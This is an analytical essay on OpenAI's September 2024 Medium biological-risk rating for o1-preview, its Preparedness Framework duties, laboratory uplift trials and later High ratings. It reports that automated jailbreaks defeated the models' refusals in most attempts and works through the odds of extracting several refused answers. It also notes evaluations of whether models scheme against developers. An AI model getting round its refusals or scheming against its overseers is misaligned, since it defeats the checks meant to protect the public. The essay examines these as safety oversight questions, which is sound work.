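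A multiplier of 1.4 would raise a 10% success rate to 14%, and one of 2.6 would raise it to 26%. OpenAI never put a number on "meaningfully improved assistance", so it is impossible to say whether either increase qualifies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives a rough sense of scale. Its forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Hong and colleagues' interval excludes a fivefold uplift for mid-2025 models, at least on tasks like theirs.

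### Why did the models help so little?

If OpenAI's premise is right, novices should have struggled most with work that depended on touch and sight. In the trial, this was only partly true. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because beginners normally learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor, but more than half of the participants with only the internet managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, so demonstration seems to matter, though online videos could supply much of it.

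Assembling DNA was much harder. The models often generated wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, though they could in principle have done both tasks correctly in text. Participants with models ordered their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Over the eight weeks, participants with models lost faith in them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

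In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' transcripts. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also report that 2026 models give more accurate advice, including the right DNA fragments and assembly method, both of which an earlier model got wrong.

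Better advice may not be enough to make novices competent in the laboratory. Those who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image, so some may have been poor at getting help. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. But if bad advice explains even half of the disappointing result, developers are removing the barrier as they improve their models. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all said that they could no longer rule out their models helping people with little scientific background to make biological weapons.

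### What the trials imply for September 2024

The laboratory evidence supports OpenAI's conclusion about o1-preview better than anything OpenAI published at the time. The models in the Active Site trial were newer and stronger, and participants could show them photographs. If those models helped most beginners little or not at all, o1-preview would probably have helped them less. This assumes that stronger models help beginners more, which is likely but not certain, because using the models heavily seemed to make little difference.

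The tasks were also only a proxy for a real project. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified the DNA assembly, which made the work easier. But participants had only eight weeks of half days and could not study at home, while someone with a serious purpose could work for a year. The researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

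This evidence supports OpenAI's conclusion better than it supports the reason OpenAI gave. Novices in the trial failed partly because the models gave them wrong information, not only because they lacked hands-on skills. Both explanations support a rating below High in September 2024, but they differ on what to expect from later models. A better model would change little if the obstacle is a lack of hands-on skill, but if the obstacle is bad advice, the rating would soon be out of date.

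Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their high scores on ProtocolQA and the cloning questions, two of the multiple-choice tests OpenAI had used, yet the models gave novices poor help in the trial. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of danger, so o1-preview's near-expert result on ProtocolQA is less alarming than it looked. Its failure on the cloning questions may have been more relevant than Righetti allowed, since some of the worst advice the novices got a year later was about assembling DNA. OpenAI had no laboratory results in September 2024 from which it could have learned this.

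## What did the Medium rating oblige OpenAI to do?

The Medium rating obliged OpenAI to do very little. The Preparedness Framework set out extra precautions only for models rated High or Critical, so OpenAI could release o1-preview and o1-mini as soon as its leadership had accepted the Medium rating. OpenAI did take further precautions, but the rating did not require them.

OpenAI also chose these rules itself. It described the framework as one way of meeting voluntary commitments it made in July 2023, and its leadership could amend the document by much the same process it used to approve a rating. This has partly changed, because OpenAI designed its later *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

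### The three safety baselines

The framework contains three "safety baselines", which cover security, release and further development.

| Baseline | Score that counts | Rule | Effect on o1-preview (Medium on both scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset protection | Pre-mitigation | From High upwards, OpenAI must harden its security against theft of the model. | None |
| Restricting deployment | Post-mitigation | OpenAI may release a model only at Medium or below. | Release allowed |
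| Restricting development | Post-mitigation | OpenAI may develop a model further only at High or below. | Development allowed |

The security rule uses the pre-mitigation score because a thief could run a stolen model without OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI wrote that hardening "might require" limiting access to a short list of named people, or running the model only in tightly controlled environments. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the word "might" and thought OpenAI should have limited access several years earlier.

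These rules are the same for Medium and Low models. OpenAI's general duties under the framework would also have been the same for a model rated Low in every category. It had to repeat its tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled, watch for misuse, and hold a safety drill at least once a year.

A Medium rating could still have led to new duties indirectly, if the September results had led OpenAI to forecast a High rating for a later model. The security and deployment rules also apply when OpenAI makes such a forecast, because some precautions take a long time to put in place. In the system card, OpenAI called the models' biological capability a possible "leading indicator" but did not say when it expected a model to reach High.

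Raising the CBRN score from Low to Medium required an internal review, as any change to the scorecard does. The Preparedness team puts its evidence, and any protective measures it suggests, in a monthly report. The Safety Advisory Group then proposes next steps, which can include faster work on security. OpenAI told the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" and to treat a pause as the last resort. OpenAI does not appear to have published the case for o1-preview, so outsiders can't tell whether the group proposed anything beyond the new rating.

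### If the rating had been High

A High rating was a real possibility. One outside assessment in OpenAI's system card found that o1-preview was significantly better than existing models at proposing and explaining biological laboratory protocols that were "comprehensive enough for novices". The definition of High also concerns novices, though the assessment didn't show that a novice could have carried out the protocols.

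OpenAI worked through an example of a High rating in the framework, using persuasion as the category. Applied to o1-preview and biology, the steps would have been roughly these:

1. The Preparedness team would have raised the model's pre-mitigation CBRN score to High in its report and presented the test results behind the change.
2. If the advisory group's chair accepted the evidence, OpenAI would have had to hold back the release and protect the model from anyone likely to steal it. In the persuasion example these are foreign disinformation groups. For biology they would presumably be hostile states and terrorists.
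3. The Preparedness team would have drawn up safeguards to bring the risk back down to Medium, and the advisory group would have reviewed the plan.
4. The chief executive or a delegate would have accepted or rejected the High score and the plan, subject to reversal by the board.
5. Once the safeguards were in place, the Preparedness team would have repeated its tests on the protected model, looking for the worst case it could find.
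6. If those tests showed a risk of Medium or lower, an outside auditor would have checked the result before the release, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

The audit in the last step appears in OpenAI's example but not in the deployment rule, so OpenAI might have argued that it could release the model without an audit.

The requirements for a High rating would probably have delayed the launch. METR, which tested the models for autonomous capabilities, received o1-preview on 3 September, nine days before the release. OpenAI had tested earlier versions during training and might have anticipated a High rating, but nine days is very little time to design new safeguards, test them and find an auditor.

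A limited release might have been quicker. OpenAI noted in the framework that restricting a model to trusted parties could count as a mitigation. It could, for example, have offered o1-preview to vetted research institutions and kept it out of ChatGPT. Mowshowitz thought this approach could work for CBRN risks. It particularly suits the part of the High definition about people with basic training, because OpenAI could deny them access.

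The chief executive decides on both the rating and the release, which is the weak point in this procedure. If the chief executive had rejected the evidence for High, the score would have stayed at Medium and the deployment rule would not have applied. Only the board could have reversed that decision. Mowshowitz was glad that the board had this power, but he wanted the Preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board each to have a veto over risky releases. He compared the arrangement to the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers could advise against the launch but couldn't stop it.

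OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. That power doesn't depend on a High rating, so the committee could in principle delay a Medium model too.

Almost everything the framework required therefore depended on whether a model was rated Medium or High. OpenAI's duties would have been the same if it had mistakenly rated a Low model Medium, but it would have skipped every step in the list above if the model was really High. Yet its evidence that o1-preview was below High was much weaker than its evidence that the model was above Low.

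Mowshowitz had seen this problem in the framework before OpenAI applied it to o1-preview. He mostly agreed that a model that exactly reaches Medium is fine to release, but definitely not that a model is fine because it "has not met High in internal tests". He argued that no small team can find everything the internet will find after a release, so the thresholds should leave room for what testers miss. OpenAI conceded much of this in December, when it wrote that its evaluations should be seen as a "lower bound" on risk. More prompting, further training or months of use might bring out abilities the tests had missed. But the deployment rule has no safety margin for this, and a model just short of High gets the same permission as one barely at Medium.

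### Why the post-mitigation score was also Medium

OpenAI had expected safeguards to lower a model's score, and it had some evidence that they worked on o1-preview. The released versions consistently refused some stages of the biological questions. They also did well on general tests of harmful requests. On the harder of the two main sets, o1-preview responded safely 93.4% of the time and o1-mini 93.2%, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o.

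The advisory group still gave the models no credit for this. OpenAI cited only caution as its reason, but its own results also support the decision.

o1-preview resisted known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards and make it answer what it would normally refuse, much better than GPT-4o did. It scored 0.84 out of 1 on one public benchmark, while GPT-4o scored 0.22. It did much worse against automated jailbreaks, which got a valid answer to a request it had first refused in 56% of cases. For o1-mini, the figure was 85%.

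Those figures cover several kinds of harmful request, including cybercrime, harassment, and dangerous chemical and biological agents. OpenAI didn't give separate results for biology, where the models may have been more or less resistant than they were overall.

It is also hard to convert a resistance rate into a level of risk. Suppose someone needs answers to five questions that o1-preview refuses. If each attempt to get round a refusal succeeds independently 56% of the time, the chance of getting all five answers is

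0.56⁵ ≈ 0.06,

or 6%. For o1-mini, the same calculation gives 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because someone who finds a method that works will use it again. If one successful method unlocked all five answers, the chance would be 56% for o1-preview and 85% for o1-mini. Neither calculation gives much reason to rate o1-mini lower with its safeguards than without them.

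Outside scientists found that, even without a jailbreak, o1-preview sometimes answered requests for help with dual-use biology that it should have refused. They had access to versions from different stages of training, so the released model may have refused such requests more reliably.

The standard refusal test doesn't help settle the matter either. In most categories, o1-preview scored slightly better with safety training than without it, but the research version of o1-mini scored at least as well as the released version in every category. The test is probably too easy to show what the safety training added, and its detailed results have no separate category for biological or chemical weapons.

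Under the framework, OpenAI was supposed to check that safeguards had reduced the risk enough, and reliably, even in the worst case it knew of. It would have struggled to show this because automated methods could often defeat the model's refusals. Keeping the score at Medium was therefore closer to applying the framework correctly than to being extra cautious.

The Medium rating also didn't restrict OpenAI's release or further development of o1-preview. The company could release and continue developing any model with a post-mitigation score of Low or Medium. A Low score would have looked better on the scorecard, but it wouldn't have allowed OpenAI to do anything more.

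If a model had scored High before mitigations and the group had again given no credit for safeguards, its post-mitigation score would also have been High, and OpenAI could not have deployed it. To release it, OpenAI would have had to show that its safeguards were good enough to lower the score, which it avoided doing in September. Its decision to ignore safeguards for o1-preview is therefore little evidence of how strictly it would judge them when a launch depended on the result.

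### What safeguards did OpenAI have in September?

In the September card's conclusion, OpenAI wrote that it had added "commensurate safeguards and safety mitigations" for the new models. The card describes refusal training, moderation models for the most egregious content, filtering of training data, and red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model behave badly. OpenAI said that the refusal training and moderation were carried over from earlier work, so those two were not a response to the Medium rating.

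In the December card for the full o1, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its safeguards because of the models' growing abilities and "given the Medium post-mitigation risk designations for CBRN and Persuasion". The advisory group's decision not to lower the post-mitigation score didn't change what OpenAI was allowed to release, but it may have given the company a reason to strengthen its safeguards.

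How much of this was already in place in September? The safeguards on the December list differ in this respect.

The most important safeguard for biology is monitoring. OpenAI said in December that it had "enhanced" its monitoring for CBRN risks because of the Medium designation. The September system card doesn't appear to mention any monitoring specific to CBRN. OpenAI may have introduced the enhanced monitoring for the September launch without saying so, or at any time in the following twelve weeks. If it began only with the full o1, people used o1-preview for up to twelve weeks without a safeguard that OpenAI later considered appropriate to a Medium rating.

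The December list also includes deliberative alignment, a method of training models to reason about safety rules before they answer. OpenAI didn't use that name in September, but it said o1-preview could reason about its safety policies when responding to risky prompts, so some form of the method was probably already in use. One addition in December, a new way of refusing political persuasion tasks, was unrelated to biology.

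OpenAI also listed removing sensitive training data that could help people obtain or spread CBRN weapons. In September it had mentioned filtering out harmful content but had not named CBRN. This kind of filtering happens before a model's main training, so it could be a response to an earlier model's rating but not to the model's own.

The last item was security, in which OpenAI said it would "continue to invest". That is too vague to compare with anything in September.

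OpenAI gave no figures for the enhanced monitoring, such as how many conversations it flagged or how many accounts it closed. It has good reason to keep its detection methods secret, because revealing them would help people avoid detection, but totals would reveal much less. In its 2025 update on voluntary commitments, OpenAI listed four reports on misuse of its models. Judging by their titles, they dealt with state-affiliated actors, covert influence and other deception, not biology. OpenAI may have found no biological misuse to report, but readers can't tell whether that would mean there was none or that the monitoring missed it.

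### Did anyone audit the scorecard?

OpenAI wrote in the framework that independent third parties "will" audit its scorecard evaluations and the corresponding mitigations, by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. But it left the timetable to its own advisory group, leadership and board, set no deadline and did not link audits to any risk level. It could therefore release o1-preview without an audit and still say it was following the framework.

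OpenAI doesn't appear to have reported an audit of the September scorecard. It gave several outside organisations access to the models for other purposes. METR tested the models' autonomous capabilities until 9 September and couldn't confidently set an upper limit on them. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested whether the models could scheme against their developers. Neither reported checking the biological results.

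The American and British AI safety institutes came closer to checking OpenAI's results, because the US institute gave o1-preview the same cloning questions that OpenAI had used. But the institutes published their findings only after the launch, and their separate evaluation did not check whether OpenAI had reported its own results accurately.

OpenAI doesn't describe external testing as an audit either. *Strengthening safety with external testing* says independent evaluations "supplement" those OpenAI runs under the framework. OpenAI's submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an international scheme in which AI developers describe their safety practices, calls tests by METR, Apollo and the institutes an additional layer of validation.

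METR can test how a model performs on METR's tasks without knowing how OpenAI set its thresholds. To check how OpenAI reached its biological rating, an auditor would need to see those thresholds, the raw answers and the record of how the advisory group made its decision. With that access, an auditor could have checked how often o1-preview's grades agreed with the biosecurity expert's, or looked into why four of the five models had exactly the same score on the cloning questions.

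### Is a warning level without duties useful?

One defence of Medium is that it was meant as a tripwire. OpenAI used that word in its framework for the risk categories, which it chose as the minimum needed to detect an approaching catastrophe. On this view, a rating below High should serve as a warning that a danger is getting closer while there is still time to prepare. Stopping the release of every model that gives experts some help with planning would have been a heavy restriction for what OpenAI considered a limited risk.

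Publishing the pre-mitigation score also helps people outside the company. Mowshowitz pointed out that it gives an idea of what competitors' models might do, especially those with downloadable weights, whose safeguards users can remove. A government that read the September card learned that a commercially available model had reached this level, even though OpenAI did not have to change its plans.

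The lack of consequences may even have helped OpenAI rate the model more honestly. If a Medium rating had delayed the launch by three months, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to find that o1-preview was still Low, and the definition was vague enough to allow that. Since nothing depended on the rating, the advisory group was free to be cautious.

But this also means the group's caution proves little, because it is easy to choose the higher of two ratings when both lead to the same result. If a company can rate a model Medium and then do exactly what it would have done at Low, the public has to trust it to respond sensibly. OpenAI's enhanced monitoring may have been a sensible response, but the framework didn't say what monitoring a Medium model needed or how well it had to work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, in the newsletter ailabwatch, makes a similar complaint about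 the 2025 version, from which OpenAI removed the Medium level. It says the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance OpenAI needs, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

The defenders are right that Medium didn't need to restrict releases to be useful, but it could have come with duties much less burdensome than a delay. OpenAI could have promised to publish a forecast of when it expected a model to reach High, or to describe its monitoring in broad terms. An audit of the biological tests would have been especially worthwhile at Medium, because an auditor could have found weaknesses in the tests before OpenAI had to rely on them to decide whether a more capable model was safe to release.

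## Did the rating give early warning of a High rating?

OpenAI first treated a model as High for biological risk on 17 July 2025, just over ten months after it rated o1-preview Medium. So OpenAI was right about the direction of later risk ratings when it said that help for experts "may provide a leading indicator of future developments". But to be useful as a warning, the rating also had to give some idea of how soon a High model would arrive.

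In OpenAI's August 2024 trial of GPT-4o, novices apparently gained more from the model than experts did. There had been some reason to expect models to help experts first, since experts are better than novices at discarding a model's bad advice.

### OpenAI's biological ratings after o1-preview

| Date | Model | Level | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2024 | o1 | Medium | Helps experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. Does not enable non-experts, because it "cannot replace" laboratory skills. |
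| 31 January 2025 | o3-mini | Medium | The same, except that the models "cannot yet replace" those skills. |
| 25 February 2025 | Deep research | Medium | Helps experts as before. Several tests put OpenAI's models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Below High | Help experts as before, and are still "on the cusp" of helping novices. |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High | No "definitive evidence" of help to novices, but a further gain over models already on the cusp. |
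| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Meets the High threshold, by OpenAI's own assessment. |

For the full o1, OpenAI repeated its September reasons almost word for word. In the card for o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) added the word "yet". This edit, though perhaps minor, was the first hint in these summaries that the argument about laboratory skills might stop applying.

The clear change came 25 days later, in OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, which covered a ChatGPT feature that browses the web and writes reports using an early version of o3. OpenAI dropped the claim that its models did not enable non-experts, and wrote instead that several biology evaluations showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known threats, which would raise their rating to High. It expected models to reach that level "in the near future" and said it was investing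 more in safeguards. It also urged others to prepare, for example by improving the physical security of materials that could contribute to such threats.

This was a much better warning than the one in September, because OpenAI said what it expected and that it would happen soon. It came almost five months before ChatGPT agent.

The results OpenAI had published for o3-mini in January gave little sign that a High rating was near. On open-ended ProtocolQA, which tests troubleshooting of faulty laboratory protocols, o3-mini scored 18% without safeguards and 23% with them, while the median expert scored 42%. OpenAI said the released version performed much like o1-preview. On the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, all the models did about equally well.

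One possible explanation is that OpenAI had already seen better results from o3, since it tests models during training. Another is that it had started to read the old results differently. In January it published a new baseline for the tacit-knowledge test, in which an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. o1-preview had scored 69% in September, so it would have beaten roughly four in five of the experts. If scores like that put a model on the cusp of High, o1-preview may have been close too. OpenAI did not say in its February summary which evaluations were decisive, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

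OpenAI repeated the warning in April. In June, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said OpenAI expected "upcoming" models to reach High. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that this meant "some of the successors" of o3. OpenAI gave no exact timeframe, and ChatGPT agent came out four weeks later.

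### The new yardstick of April 2025

Between the two ratings, OpenAI also changed the scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, replaced the 2023 version and kept only the High and Critical levels. OpenAI said it removed Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must have them during development as well.

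That explanation fits the rules of the 2023 framework, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's system cards. For o3-mini, OpenAI listed "heightened monitoring" for CBRN and persuasion "given their Medium risk levels". In the deep research card, it again cited Medium ratings as a reason for stronger safeguards. Either the level influenced what OpenAI did, or the company would have added the monitoring anyway and used "Medium" as shorthand for its reason.

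Under the 2025 definition, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI measures the assistance against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

The fixed date matters because the 2023 framework had compared models with "existing resources", which keep improving as AI spreads. In an invented example, 10% of novices could complete some task with the tools of 2021, 16% with everything available in early 2025, and 19% with a new model. The new model adds three percentage points to what people already have, but nine to what they had in 2021. With a moving baseline, a developer could release a long series of models without any of them appearing to help much, because their small gains would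 not be added together as they are with a fixed one.

OpenAI also narrowed the definition of High in one respect. In 2023, a model was High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat. The new version counts such help only at Critical, and only if the threat is "highly dangerous", so a model that enabled an expert to develop a weaker novel threat would reach neither level on that basis. This removed an early warning, because OpenAI had argued in 2023 that weak novel threats were a leading indicator of catastrophic ones.

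#### How would OpenAI have reported o1-preview?

The card for o3 and o4-mini is the best guide because it was the first under the new framework. In it, OpenAI (2025) reused the September 2024 sentences about help with operational planning, the limited risk and the leading indicator, but left out the clause saying that this met the Medium threshold. It reported that the models did not reach High.

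OpenAI would presumably have described o1-preview in the same way. Its finding about experts would have been a comment attached to a rating of "below High". GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low, would also have been "below High", so the rating would not have shown the rise from Low to Medium, which was the news in September 2024.

This assumes that OpenAI would still have concluded that o1-preview did not help novices enough. The 2021 baseline might have made that harder to argue, since any help would have looked at least as large against the resources of 2021 as against those of 2024. But the September tests included no novices, so OpenAI could not have measured the help against either baseline. The change to novel threats would have made OpenAI's case easier, since it would only have needed to rule out help with the highly dangerous novel threats that count as Critical.

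### Two standards of proof

In September 2024 OpenAI said that its models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats", although its tests had only failed to show such help. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company again had no proof that ChatGPT Agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, but treated it as High as a precaution. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that this was a first for OpenAI.

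ChatGPT agent can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks of many steps. Its biology results were better than those of earlier models in some places and no better in others:

| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|
| Open-ended ProtocolQA | Best score of any model tested, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Virology troubleshooting | No higher than earlier models; even GPT-4o beat the average human score of 40% |
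| Tacit knowledge | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the expert consensus (80%) |
| Ten very hard literature questions | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |

SecureBio, which ran the last of these tests, picked questions that o3 usually got wrong and that depended on thorough searching. It found the agent roughly as good as o3 at tasks where searching and combining sources didn't help much, so the agent's advantage was real but fairly specific to search-heavy tasks.

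OpenAI also had seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity use a version of the agent without safeguards for three to five hours each. They thought it could help people considerably, above all graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. The 2023 scale had left these people between "existing experts" and beginners. The experts thought inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skills and critical judgement. They also found wrong details that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months, but warned that a resourceful novice might persist.

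In 2024, the need for laboratory skills was OpenAI's whole argument for rating o1-preview below High. By the same argument, ChatGPT agent would have been Medium. The later laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no detectable help to novices on its main measure. This suggests that OpenAI applied High because of an ability that was possible but not established, though it doesn't show that the company was wrong to do so.

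The difference between the two standards can be put in simple terms. Let p be the probability that a model really is High, M the cost of missing this, and F the cost of calling a model High when it isn't. Treating the model as High has the lower expected cost when

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, OpenAI should treat a model as High whenever p exceeds 10%. Suppose, for illustration, that p was 15% for o1-preview and 30% for ChatGPT agent. A company that waits until High is more likely than not would rate neither model High, while a company that uses the 10% rule would rate both High. A company that switches from the first rule to the second between the two launches would give the models different ratings, even if the second model is no more capable.

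OpenAI said it chose High because recent improvements that might each look minor could together carry a model over the threshold. That is a sensible way to treat a gradual risk, and it fits the fixed 2021 baseline. Fortune (2025) quotes one OpenAI employee as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for applying High without definitive evidence.

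A mistaken High rating had also become less disruptive. By June 2025, OpenAI had put early versions of its safeguards on o3 and other models rated below High, including monitors that block suspicious biological answers and send some cases to human reviewers. Rating a new model High therefore no longer meant holding it back while the company built protections from scratch. The date of the rating may partly reflect when the safeguards were ready, though this doesn't show that OpenAI delayed the rating until then.

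### What do the ten months measure?

AI models improved, but their test scores don't establish that they took ten months to go from helping experts to helping beginners. On open-ended ProtocolQA, o1-preview was probably near o3-mini's 23%. OpenAI reported 43% for a version of o3 with web access in April 2025, although it later lowered that figure after removing results that may have come from answers found online. But on the tacit-knowledge test, o1-preview had already scored 69% in 2024, and no model had passed 80% by July 2025.

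During the ten months, OpenAI also redefined High and lowered its standard of proof. Using that interval to predict when models will reach Critical would therefore mean extrapolating OpenAI's growing caution as well as its models' growing abilities.

The end of the period is also uncertain. OpenAI used the same precautionary wording for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, and in 2026 it was still only "treating" the launch of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biologists, as High. OpenAI wrote more plainly in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that it had "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol "meet" the High threshold. The gap is 26 months instead of ten if it is measured to that statement.

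The firmer wording may not reflect a jump in ability. Mowshowitz reports that with GPT-6.2, results fell slightly on the High-level biology tests and rose slightly overall on the Critical-level tests. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he isn't confident of this.

A result from October 2026 gives another way to date when OpenAI's models reached High. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI now uses 80% as its indicative threshold for High on a test of biological risk knowledge it developed with Gryphon Scientific. GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights as the flagship GPT-6 Astra, scored 78.3%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for abilities that safety training may hide, the score rose to 85.0%. With that adjustment, the model passed the thresholds on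 three of four evaluations.

This test looks like the tacit-knowledge test from 2024, since Gryphon helped write both and OpenAI again took the most common of 32 answers. If so, o1-preview was about 11 points short of today's threshold. ChatGPT agent was also below the threshold when OpenAI treated it as High, and even GPT-Rosalind-6 crosses it only if its refusals count in its favour. The questions may have changed, and OpenAI never relied on one test alone. Still, these scores fit the view that OpenAI applied High in July 2025 before its tests clearly justified doing so.

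### Was Medium any use as a warning?

The best argument for the Medium rating is that OpenAI used the time before a High rating to prepare its safeguards. It cited the Medium rating when it strengthened its monitoring, then put early versions of its full safeguards on models that didn't strictly need them. OpenAI says this experience significantly improved its technical systems and helped it fix problems in its human review. By the time it treated a model as High, it had working protections ready to activate. If it had waited for proof that a model had reached the High threshold for helping novices, it might have had to choose between a long delay and a poorly protected release.

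Medium ratings in other categories also came before higher ones. Deep research was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium for cybersecurity, in February 2025, and by November 2026 the company had rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical. o3-mini was the first to reach Medium for model autonomy. OpenAI later split that category, and GPT-6.2 Astra became the company's first public model to reach High in one of the parts, AI self-improvement. The exception is persuasion, which OpenAI removed from the framework in 2025 before any model had reached High.

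But this pattern is weak evidence for the indicator. AI models were improving quickly at almost everything, so someone who knew nothing about the Medium ratings could have predicted that later models would score higher. The biological rating would add information only if it helped predict when a High rating would come better than general progress did.

The rating gave very little information about when a High rating might come. OpenAI used the "leading indicator" sentence for o1-preview, o1, o3-mini and o3 without ever giving a date or a probability. The level itself was just as uninformative. OpenAI rated both o1-preview and deep research Medium, even though it said that o1-preview did not enable non-experts and that deep research was on the cusp of helping them. Someone who followed only the scorecard would have seen no change in the biology rating between September 2024 and the end of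 February 2025, although OpenAI's opinion had changed a great deal.

The evidence behind the Medium rating was also poorly suited to showing how close models were to a High rating. By January 2025, OpenAI said the long written questions were nearing saturation, which left little room to measure further progress. The troubleshooting questions were more relevant to novices, but OpenAI had not based the Medium rating on them.

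The rating also didn't commit OpenAI to preparing for High. Its preparations in 2025 were voluntary until it decided that a model was likely to cross the threshold. The new framework explicitly requires OpenAI to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to reach a threshold, even if it has made no formal finding. But the framework doesn't require OpenAI to tell the public when it makes that forecast.

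The February 2025 statement is better described as the early warning. It was directly about novices, and OpenAI promised more work on safeguards alongside it. It also didn't depend on the Medium level. OpenAI abolished that level seven weeks later and repeated the warning the next day in the system card for o3 and o4-mini.
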